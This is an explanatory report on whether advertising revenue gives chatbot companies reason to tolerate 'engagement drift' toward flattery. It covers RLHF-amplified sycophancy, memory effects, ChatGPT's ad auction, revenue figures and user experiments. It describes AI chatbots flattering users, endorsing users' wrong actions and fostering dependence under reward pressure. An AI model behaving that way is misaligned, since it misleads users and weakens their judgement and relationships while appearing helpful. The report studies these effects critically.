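# Whether advertising makes chatbot companies more likely to tolerate engagement drift

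## What engagement drift is and why advertising might protect it

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini is a program that answers people in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to give answers people find useful. Companies keep changing their chatbots after release. Many changes fix faults or add abilities, but some make the chatbot more agreeable, more flattering or more likely to prolong a conversation, and people may then use it more without getting anything better from it.

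Engagement drift is a gradual change in a deployed chatbot's behaviour, across updates or through feedback and memory, that raises use without serving users better. How a company earns money may affect how it responds to such a change. Some chatbot companies rely on subscriptions and contracts with businesses. OpenAI added a third source of revenue in early 2026, when it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. By August, they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Critics of the move argue that a company that has to satisfy advertisers has more reason to tolerate engagement drift.

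### How a chatbot changes after release

In the year after OpenAI put its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes these updates. Engineers take a base model and train it to imitate a broad set of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weights on those signals shape the model's behaviour. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then merge them into one candidate update.

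Before launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test on the candidate version, giving different versions to randomly chosen users and comparing what they do. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use. These measures track whether people like or use a version, so they may not distinguish one that people enjoy from one that does them good.

Ratings can also push a model towards agreement when nobody intends it. This is usually called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users beyond what the facts warrant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when this happens under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The direction of the change depends on the covariance, in the model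 before this training, between endorsing the user's belief and earning a high reward. If p is the share of answers that endorse the belief, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap between the average reward of those answers and the average reward of the rest. For example, if the model endorses a belief in 40 percent of its answers and those answers score half a point higher on average, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.12. Because it is positive, training starts to increase that share. A slight preference among raters for hearing that they are right can be enough to create the gap. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

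A company can change a chatbot without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Rewriting one line can change the chatbot's tone for every user within hours.

Many chatbots store facts and opinions from earlier conversations and feed them into later ones, so a chatbot can grow more agreeable towards a particular user between updates. *PersistBench* (2026) ran five models on 200 test prompts with and without stored memories, and all five were substantially less sycophantic without them. The failure rate without memories was still about 30 percent, though that may be too high because the model that graded the answers could see the memories in both conditions. The way a system stores past conversations also seems to matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that simply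 reread the old chats, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories from the chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles raised agreement in some models but not in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, possibly because Llama was poor at building the profiles.

### What counts as drift, and as tolerating it

One half of the definition is easier to check than the other. Any company can count messages or daily active users, the number of people who use a service on a given day. But whether a change serves users better often becomes clear only after the conversation has ended. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for chatbots to have a mode that aims at long-term well-being, lists the outcomes that would matter: less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. These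 take days or weeks to appear, and companies rarely measure them.

Sycophancy is the most likely form of drift, but either can occur without the other. A chatbot that has always flattered people to the same degree is sycophantic but has not drifted. Drift without flattery is also possible, for example if a chatbot learns over several updates to end each reply with a teaser.

A company tolerates drift when it leaves such a change in place, either after noticing it or by not looking for it. It may not see the change. OpenAI, for example, had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy when it released the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Or it may see the change and leave it, perhaps because the new version is popular and a correction would annoy people. A company can also seek the change by making time spent a target and training towards it. That goes further than tolerating drift,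 and much of the public argument is about it. But a company could keep a promise not to optimise for time spent, like the one in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), and still tolerate a great deal of drift that arrived by accident.

The hardest case to judge is a company that hasn't noticed the drift. If it has no workable test for a subtle change in tone, it hasn't chosen to ignore the change. But if it tracks use by the hour and has never paid for a test of sycophancy, that is a choice, and money may have influenced it.

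Most criticism of chatbot advertising concerns answers that lean towards a sponsor's product, rather than engagement drift. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) asks how users could trust a model that its owner had tuned to produce advertising revenue, and proposes strictly separating the teams that optimise ads from those that work on the model's behaviour. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers. If it keeps that promise, answers will not lean towards sponsors, but drift could continue as before, because a chatbot that holds people's attention still creates more places to show ads.

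### Four cases

Suppose an update makes a chatbot end every answer with a follow-up question. People will probably use it more, since they tend to reply when asked something, but whether they benefit depends on the question. In Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising*, Eric Seufert, an analyst of the advertising business, imagines someone asking how to get around Disney World without a car. A chatbot that asks where the person is staying and whether children are coming can give better advice. It can also choose a better-matched ad, which is why Seufert uses the example. But someone who asks for the boiling point of water doesn't need a follow-up question. *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic's early-2026 statement on keeping Claude free of ads, similarly says that the most useful exchange may be a short one that settles the request. Asking a question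 after every answer is drift unless a trial shows that people who get the questions are better served than people who don't.

Picking a friendlier personality from a menu isn't engagement drift, even if the user then chats for twice as long, because the user made the change and can undo it. Anderson and colleagues want more such choices, and suggest letting people set the chatbot to act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. But a user who chooses a warm tone hasn't asked to hear falsehoods. Drift has still occurred if, after some updates, the friendly setting they chose praises plans it would once have questioned, and people use it more for that reason.

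If a tutor's encouragement keeps pupils practising and they learn more as a result, the increase in use is an improvement. Encouragement for a correct step is not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points out that judging sycophancy requires knowing whether the user was right. A tutor that praised wrong steps might raise pupils' ratings and hours of use just as much, and only a test of what pupils had learned would distinguish the two tutors.

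The last case is a recommendation that favours an advertiser. Anthropic describes a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress, surroundings and habits, while an ad-funded one would also have reason to consider whether the conversation offered a chance to sell something. Recommending a sponsor's mattress over a better one would harm the user, but it would not be engagement drift because it does not increase use. It may well reduce use once people notice.

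### The argument in four premises

The claim that advertising protects drift rests on four premises:

1. Agreeable behaviour raises use.
2. Extra use is worth more to a company that lives on advertising than to one that lives on subscribers or businesses.
3. Companies let that value affect whether they correct a change.
4. Opposing forces do not cancel the effect.

The conclusion is a comparison. It does not require that ad-funded companies never correct drift, or that other companies always do.

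Agreeable behaviour raises use only if people who receive a more agreeable version of a chatbot come back more often, or stay longer, than similar people who receive a less agreeable one. High ratings are not enough to show this, because someone may enjoy a flattering answer but tire of the flattery within a month. The effect has to last long enough to appear in retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month.

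The second premise is about the marginal revenue of use, the extra money a company earns when people use its product a little more. With a chatbot, Seufert writes, "each query is an opportunity to serve an ad". A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing more for an extra question, and answering it uses the company's computing power. Companies without ads may still gain from extra use, though. Subscribers who enjoy a chatbot may be more likely to renew, and Anderson and colleagues list retention targets and usage-based pricing, neither of which involves advertising, among the commercial pressures that reward continued use. The use that drift creates may also be worth little to advertisers. According to OpenAI, most campaigns in ChatGPT now run on bids for clicks or outcomes, and an hour of consoling talk may produce neither. Seufert would reply that when a conversation has no commercial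 content, the system can use information about the person instead. The premise holds only if, after all this, extra use still earns more for an ad-funded company than for others. If it doesn't, drift may still be a problem, but no more so at an ad-funded company than elsewhere.

The third premise requires some way for revenue to influence the people who decide what to fix. This can happen directly, in a meeting where the version with higher use wins. It can also happen through budgets, if a company pays for close measurement of what its income depends on and little else. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in a piece that Advisor Perspectives republished, described how it could happen without bad intent. Staff at OpenAI could easily defend a little more charm in ChatGPT as making the product friendlier, it could increase time spent, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. The premise would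 fail at a company where the staff responsible for the chatbot's behaviour never saw use or revenue figures and had the power to stop a launch.

The opposing forces include irritated users who leave, paying customers who need accurate answers, lawsuits, regulators, advertisers who dislike scandal and the computing cost of every extra message. The argument can hold even if these forces are strong, as long as they don't offset the additional reward at an ad-funded company. They might offset it, because a service with a billion users draws more scrutiny than a small one.

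### Who makes the argument

The general worry is older than ads in ChatGPT. When OpenAI was only considering them, Axios' *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads* (2024) warned that advertising could separate the interests of AI companies from those of their customers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) described the industry as copying social media by trying to make money from attention. Olson's column comes closest to the argument about drift. As evidence that small changes can be profitable, Olson cites Meta's second quarter of 2025, when engagement rose 8 percent and ad revenue rose 22 percent. These figures don't show how much of the added revenue came from engagement, since a company can also raise prices or show more ads.

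The best-known critic is Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI and resigned in February 2026, the week ads arrived. Her essay in *The New York Times* was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." As SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports, she does not object to advertising itself, because models are expensive to run. Her chief concern is that ads could manipulate people by drawing on what they told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs when they thought it had no agenda. She expects the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubts that later ones will, because depending on ads will give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". As a precedent, she cites Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies and then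 broke both promises.

That is mainly an argument about personal data. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* includes a further charge about drift in its account of the essay, that OpenAI already optimises for engagement and has made the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings. If so, it is more believable that OpenAI would tolerate drift, but the behaviour also began before the advertising that is supposed to encourage it.

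Hitzig offers three remedies. Profits from one group of customers, such as businesses, could pay for free access for everyone else. Failing that, an independent body could have binding authority over the use of people's data, or a trust or cooperative could hold the data under a legal duty to act in users' interests. The subsidy bears most directly on drift, because it would make income depend less on how much people use the chatbot. Control over data would not stop a chatbot from becoming more ingratiating, unless the controllers also had a say over its behaviour. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous*, Gizmodo doubts that oversight would hold, pointing to Meta, which set up an oversight board and, in Gizmodo's view, routinely ignored it. Hitzig now has a competing interest, since by April 2026 she was working at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor,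 as the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) noted when it hosted her.

Anthropic states the incentive more directly than Hitzig does. It argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. It also argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once they enter revenue targets and product planning, which is a version of the third premise. Finally, because developers do not fully understand how models turn goals into behaviour, an advertising system could have effects that nobody predicted. This last point is particularly relevant to drift, which can happen without anyone choosing it.

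Anthropic sells subscriptions and business contracts, and it released the statement alongside a Super Bowl campaign that mocked the arrival of ads in AI (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*). The company concedes that opt-in ads might avoid some of the problems, that its own choice has drawbacks, and that other companies could reasonably decide otherwise. But it overstates its case when it describes a helpful answer as Claude's "only incentive", because a subscription company also gains when people grow attached to its product. It also appeals to the history of ad-supported products without giving examples.

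### The case for advertising

Advertising's defenders argue first that it widens access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the Super Bowl campaign by saying that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI also wants to reach the billions who cannot pay for subscriptions. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made the same case at Davos, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). Bryan Kim's *Of course they're putting ads in AI* (2026) reports that between 5 and 10 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were paying, and that most of the others wanted help with emails, searches or everyday advice, for which a monthly fee seems too much. Kim is not a disinterested source, since he works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and invites founders who are building advertising systems for AI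 to get in touch, but his arithmetic is hard to dispute.

A student who could not otherwise afford a chatbot may be far better off with one that flatters a little too much. The access argument therefore gives a reason to accept some drift if wide access requires it, but it gives no reason to expect less drift.

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, goes further and denies that advertisers' and users' interests conflict. In *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI* (December 2025), he argues that "advertising would make ChatGPT a better product". Free access brings in more people, who use it more and give more feedback, and their responses to personalised ads show the company what they want, which helps it improve the answers. On this view, extra use is mostly a sign that the product is useful. Seufert, whose podcast has advertising-technology sponsors, adds that the dangers critics describe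 are "design risks masquerading as a business model flaw". A company can generate answers in one system and select ads in another, keep ads away from sensitive subjects, and show none when nothing suitable is available.

Seufert's separation addresses answers that favour sponsors, but it does little about drift, for the reason already given. Thompson challenges the drift argument directly, treating more feedback as a way to improve answers. But Shapira and colleagues show that when raters favour agreement, training on their preferences makes a model more agreeable, and more ratings with the same bias would not remove that bias. Thompson is therefore right about advertising only to the extent that people return to a chatbot because it helped them rather than because it pleased them.

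## Which chatbots carry advertising and how the ads work

Whether ads reward longer conversations depends partly on where they appear. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot show ads during conversations. Google sells ads in its AI search results, but said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for them in the Gemini app. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads they see later on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

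### How ads came to ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman described advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI and worried about what it would do to users' trust. Fastline Marketing Group's *What the platform launched, what observers found* pairs that remark with his later explanation that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon test ads in the United States. The same day, it extended ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month plan, to every country where it offers ChatGPT.

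The test began on February 9. By late March, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company had seen no effect on its measures of consumer trust, and users were dismissing few ads. OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May it opened Ads Manager, a self-service tool for buying ads, and began letting advertisers pay per click. By August 11 ads had expanded to the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that it would add 31 European countries the following week. By September 24 advertisers could reach users in 63 countries, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026).

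In that time advertising went from a test to what OpenAI calls "one pillar" of its business, alongside consumer subscriptions, sales to companies and fees from developers who build on its models. Rijo points out that OpenAI began describing ads this way while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. A native ad resembles the material around it, so the present format may not last.

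ChatGPT shows ads only to logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. People on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans don't see them, nor do users who say they are under 18 or whom OpenAI's software predicts are under 18. OpenAI has promised always to offer a plan without ads, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI did not rule out putting them on other paid plans.

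Go subscribers must upgrade to Plus or Pro to avoid ads. Free users can also opt out by accepting fewer free messages a day. This lower limit is a sensible way to control costs, since every answer takes computing power, but it means OpenAI already ties how much free users can chat to whether they bring in ad revenue.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

In OpenAI's example of an ad, a user asks the chatbot for help planning a potluck dinner. Below the chatbot's tips is a grocer's listing for an enchilada kit, marked as sponsored.

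The ad system must first check that the user is eligible and that the conversation is not close to a sensitive subject, such as health or politics. It then infers what the user is trying to do. In October 2026, OpenAI described a custom language model that interprets a user's intent over several turns, runs the auction and serves the ad (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Someone planning an event who mentions the guest count, budget and dietary needs gives the model more information about their intent than someone who asks only one question.

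ChatGPT's ad system then matches ads to the conversation by comparing it with the text of each ad, the web page the ad leads to and the advertiser's "context hint", a short description of the conversations in which the product might be relevant. Search advertisers typically bid on keywords instead. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers, puts the limit for a hint at 280 characters. A hint does not guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers.

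If the user has left personalisation on, the system also draws on past chats, stored memories and the ads they have clicked or hidden. Someone who once asked for gluten-free recipes might then see an ad for a different meal kit. Turning personalisation off removes this information but not the ads, which the system can still match to the current conversation.

When several ads fit, OpenAI holds a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. Usually, such an auction multiplies each advertiser's bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. The winner pays only what it needed to bid to match the runner-up's result. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $5 for a click and has a relevance score of 0.4, which gives 2.0. A grocer bids $3 but scores 0.8, which gives 2.4, so the grocer wins. It pays 2.0 divided by 0.8, or $2.50. A more relevant ad can therefore beat a higher bid, and a better understanding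 of what the user wants helps OpenAI choose relevant ads.

The winning ad appears below the answer, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a line or two of text, an image and a link. Each ad unit normally shows one advertiser, but MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a trial on a small subset of ads that puts several advertisers in the same unit. If OpenAI adopts that format widely, it will have more ad space to sell without needing more conversations.

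Advertisers can pay for impressions (each time a user is shown an ad) or only for clicks (cost-per-click pricing). The price of a thousand impressions is called the CPM. Advertisers can also have the system look for users who are likely to buy something or sign up. In one version of this option, the advertiser still pays per click, but the system tries to find the clicks most likely to lead to a sale.

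To measure an ad's results, an advertiser can install OpenAI's Pixel, code that reports what visitors do on the advertiser's website, or send sales records through a connection called the Conversions API. Advertisers receive totals and never see the conversations. Figures for impressions and clicks refresh about every 15 minutes, much sooner than any harm from drift would become visible.

### What outside studies found

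In August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit using 91 simulated accounts. The accounts represented people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. The researchers used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That is about one ad for every 35 conversations. Retailers and information-sector companies placed roughly 57 percent of the ads, and the researchers found that the ads were clearly separated from the answers.

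Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. For each extra $1,000 in median household income, the odds of getting one were about 2 percent lower. If that pattern holds over a wide range of incomes, a $50,000 increase would lower the odds by more than half. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

They could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted particular areas, or the accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. Simulated accounts also can't show how many ads real people see. If real users show the same pattern, much of the ad revenue from extra use will come from the people least able to pay for a plan without ads. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa later discussed the findings in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), written for the Brookings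 Institution, a research organisation in Washington.

Companies that sell marketing tools have published higher counts. In June, Robinson (2026) reviewed more than 400,000 responses for the AI marketing company Evertune and found ads in about 13 percent of them (*ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*). Games had the lowest rate of the 12 prompt categories, at 6.7 percent. But by September, Southern (2026) was reporting ads in almost half of gaming chats among desktop users in the United States (*ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*).

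Part of that gap may arise because Robinson's figure is for single responses, while Southern's is for whole chats, which can contain many responses. If every response had an independent 6.7 percent chance of carrying an ad, a chat with nine responses would have a 46 percent chance of containing at least one. Most chats are probably shorter than that, so OpenAI may also have been showing more ads by September. Conversation length still matters to a company that sells ads in chats, because each additional response is another chance to show one.

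The subject of a conversation also affects whether ads appear. Adthena, another company that serves advertisers, tried more than 1,500 prompts for its *ChatGPT ads trial* early in ChatGPT's test of ads, when only people in the United States saw them. Words such as "best", "new" and "buy" reliably triggered ads, while emotional language seemed to make little difference. Most ads appeared after the first prompt, but some appeared only after Adthena had tried the same query three or four times.

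A long emotional conversation produces few of these signals, which weakens the link between drift and ad revenue, at least for the early system. The link is stronger if a chatbot's agreeable behaviour makes people return to it for everything, including shopping, or if its flattery encourages them to buy things they were unsure about.

### Where the other companies stand

Microsoft shows ads in Copilot, and Google shows them in its AI search. Both draw the ads from campaigns that advertisers already run. In a comparison from May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes Copilot's ads as paid ads that Microsoft keeps separate from the assistant's own response. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes in more detail how such a system can work. A component called the Opportunity Gate looks for points in a conversation that have commercial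 potential and where an ad is unlikely to harm the user's experience. An AI agent then retrieves suitable ads, ranks them and chooses which to show.

In a 20-day online experiment in Copilot, AdsWorldEngine raised revenue per thousand opportunities by 22 percent and the frequency of ads by 74 percent. The gain came from changing which ads appeared and when, and didn't require a more talkative or flattering assistant. An ad-funded company can therefore increase its income without tolerating drift. It could also do both, though, and once it has become better at filling conversations with ads, each extra conversation may be worth more to it.

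Google's AI search products include AI Overviews, which are generated summaries that appear with search results, and AI Mode, which lets people search through a conversation. Advertisers' existing search, shopping and app campaigns can place ads above or below an AI Overview and, in some countries, inside it. Google also offers the Gemini app, a general chatbot much like ChatGPT. In January, two days before OpenAI announced its test, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the app, as Fortune (2026) reported. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, found it "interesting" that OpenAI had turned to ads so early and suggested that it might need the revenue. Unlike Anthropic, Google made no commitment about the future.

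Anthropic made that pledge on February 4, 2026. The pledge rules out sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, answers that advertisers have influenced, and product placements that the user did not ask for. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has abandoned advertising, while OpenAI has adopted it. Perplexity began testing ads in late 2024 as sponsored follow-up questions. This format was unusually relevant to the concern about drift because the ads themselves encouraged users to keep asking questions.

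Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, the chatbot made by his AI company, xAI. That would put ads closer to the chatbot's answers than OpenAI puts them, but it is unclear how much of the plan xAI has carried out.

### Ads in the chat and ads that draw on it

In a 2025 notice, *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta said it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the posts and ads on its other apps. For example, someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking may later see an ad for boots on Instagram. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites the notice.

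This gives Meta a different incentive from OpenAI's. OpenAI shows ads inside chats, so each further answer is another place where one could appear. Meta uses what it learns from chats to choose ads it shows elsewhere, so it can advertise hiking boots whether a conversation about hiking lasted two minutes or an hour. A long conversation could even reduce Meta's income if the person would otherwise have spent the time scrolling past ads on Instagram.

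Meta still gains when people reveal more, and people may confide more in a chatbot that is warm and never disagrees. Meta has less reason than OpenAI to tolerate drift that only lengthens conversations, but it may have as much reason to tolerate drift that makes people more open about their wishes and worries. If Meta also sold ads within Meta AI, it would have both incentives.

Wang (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, examined the web traffic of AI chatbots and found 15 that shared the addresses of conversations, or the codes that identify them, with advertising, analytics or social media services. Several also exposed users' names or email addresses through tools such as customer-support widgets and advertising tags. Some of this sharing may only help a company measure its own marketing, but a chatbot that shows no ads may still be connected to the advertising business. Privacy and drift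 are separate problems, because how much data a company shares doesn't determine whether it earns more from longer conversations.

### Where the money comes from

A company's dependence on advertising can differ sharply from the role of ads in its chatbot. Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned roughly three quarters of its revenue that way in 2025. Microsoft earns most of its revenue from software and cloud computing, and only a small part from advertising. Anthropic has no advertising revenue from Claude and relies on subscriptions and sales to businesses. The Gemini app had no ads of its own in January, although Google is one of the world's largest advertising companies. ChatGPT does have ads, but OpenAI still earns most of its money in other ways.

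Businesses are OpenAI's largest source of revenue. The investment research firm Sacra puts their share at more than half in mid-2026 and found that sales to them were growing faster than the company as a whole. Advertising revenue was tiny in the spring but has grown quickly. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* reports that its annualised run rate rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion on August 31. An annualised run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so the August figure corresponds to about $83 million a month.

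At an industry event in early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that ChatGPT's ad revenue had been running at an annual rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Cyber Monday, November 30, is one of the busiest online shopping days of the year, so the higher figure may be a temporary peak.

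Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November. Some earlier accounts gave $70 billion, a figure that counted sales through partners in full and that Mills (2026) corrected in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

| Date in 2026 | Annualised ad revenue | Annualised total revenue |
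|---|---|---|
| March | $100 million | – |
| July | – | $40 billion |
| August 31 | $1 billion | – |
| Early October | – | $50 billion |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | – |
| End of November | $3 billion, after Cyber Monday | $50 billion |

Ads were about 2.5 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the end of August, based on the July total, and about 4 percent by November, or 6 percent at the Cyber Monday pace. Dividing the August ad figure by the November total gives 2 percent, but those figures are three months apart. All these shares are approximate. Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's total combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

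On these numbers, OpenAI does not yet depend on advertising. But its total revenue hardly changed between the end of September and the end of November, while ad revenue grew substantially. Landymore reports that revenue was also 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. When asked about the slowdown, an OpenAI spokesman said advertising was "scaling rapidly" and pointed to new opportunities such as cybersecurity. Managers who need growth may care more about advertising than its current share of revenue would suggest.

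Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026, $11 billion for 2027 and $100 billion by 2030. OpenAI will probably miss the 2026 figure. If ad revenue grew steadily between the reported figures and stayed at the Cyber Monday pace through December, the total for 2026 would be around $1 billion. The projection for 2029 is $53 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's entire annualised revenue in November 2026.

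## Whether agreeable chatbots keep people coming back

The first premise is that agreeable behaviour makes people use a chatbot more. One of the largest experiments on this suggests that adding flattery does not. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each, drawn at random from 30, such as how much to invest in a fund, how much money to share with a stranger and how to forecast a company's earnings.

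Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. For about a third of their decisions, they then chose without help. For another third, they talked to a chatbot the researchers set up to resemble ChatGPT, and for the rest, they talked to a version with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted up to four minutes. The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction raised that share to 77 percent.

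People liked the second version slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. On average, 65 percent of people wanted the same chatbot for a later task, but the share was 1.5 percentage points lower with the second version. That difference is marginally significant, with a margin of error from a fall of about 3 points to no change. The extra flattery is therefore unlikely to have made people much keener to return, though the result doesn't establish that they dislike it.

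The quality of the model mattered more. Half of the conversations used OpenAI's GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, and participants were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again. They were also more likely to want a chatbot's help when a task was complex or had a correct answer. Both results fit Ben Thompson's view that people return to a chatbot because it helps them.

The more sycophantic version also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. Talking to the standard chatbot moved people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82 percent of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push them apart. The extra flattery removed most of that convergence. If people always responded to flattery as they did here, a company would gain nothing by letting its chatbot drift toward it.

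But the experiment had no version less sycophantic than the standard one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the amount of agreement people like best. If so, adding flattery would not attract more use, but removing existing flattery might drive people away. A company that tolerates drift is avoiding that removal, and the experiment didn't test its effect.

### How sycophantic today's models are

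To see whether their chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Each task had two messages, one leaning each way. The models included those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026.

Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the standard chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Since 2024 the average share of supporting considerations has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces are not pushing companies to make their chatbots more sycophantic.

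The survey is too narrow to settle that. Apart from one set of replies from ChatGPT itself, the researchers collected replies through the access that companies sell to developers and supplied their own system prompt, so the results don't reflect the companies' instructions for their consumer chatbots. They rated only the first reply and didn't test the effects of stored memories or long conversations, either of which can make a chatbot more agreeable. In about 27 percent of cases, the rating system found no considerations on either side. The researchers counted those replies as evenly balanced, which may hide some differences between models.

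Comparing models by release date also misses changes that companies make after release. If a company ships a flattering update and withdraws it a few days later, the comparison will probably omit that version. And the trend would be flat if companies had already reached the level of agreement that users prefer, so a flat trend does not mean that agreement has no commercial value.

### When the subject is the user's own behaviour

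People respond differently when the question is whether they treated someone badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to see how this advice affected the people who received it.

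In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as one person in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's actions. The disputes came from an online forum whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

After these live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality and trusted it more. They also rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. But they were 25 percent more convinced that they had been right, and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This is close to engagement drift, because people were more inclined to return to a chatbot that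 had served them worse.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which chatbot the sycophantic one is compared with. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would be keen to return to such an adviser, even if its judgement were good. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

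In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged their views. The researchers produced the neutral chatbot's replies by generating an answer and then using a second request to remove any validating language. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

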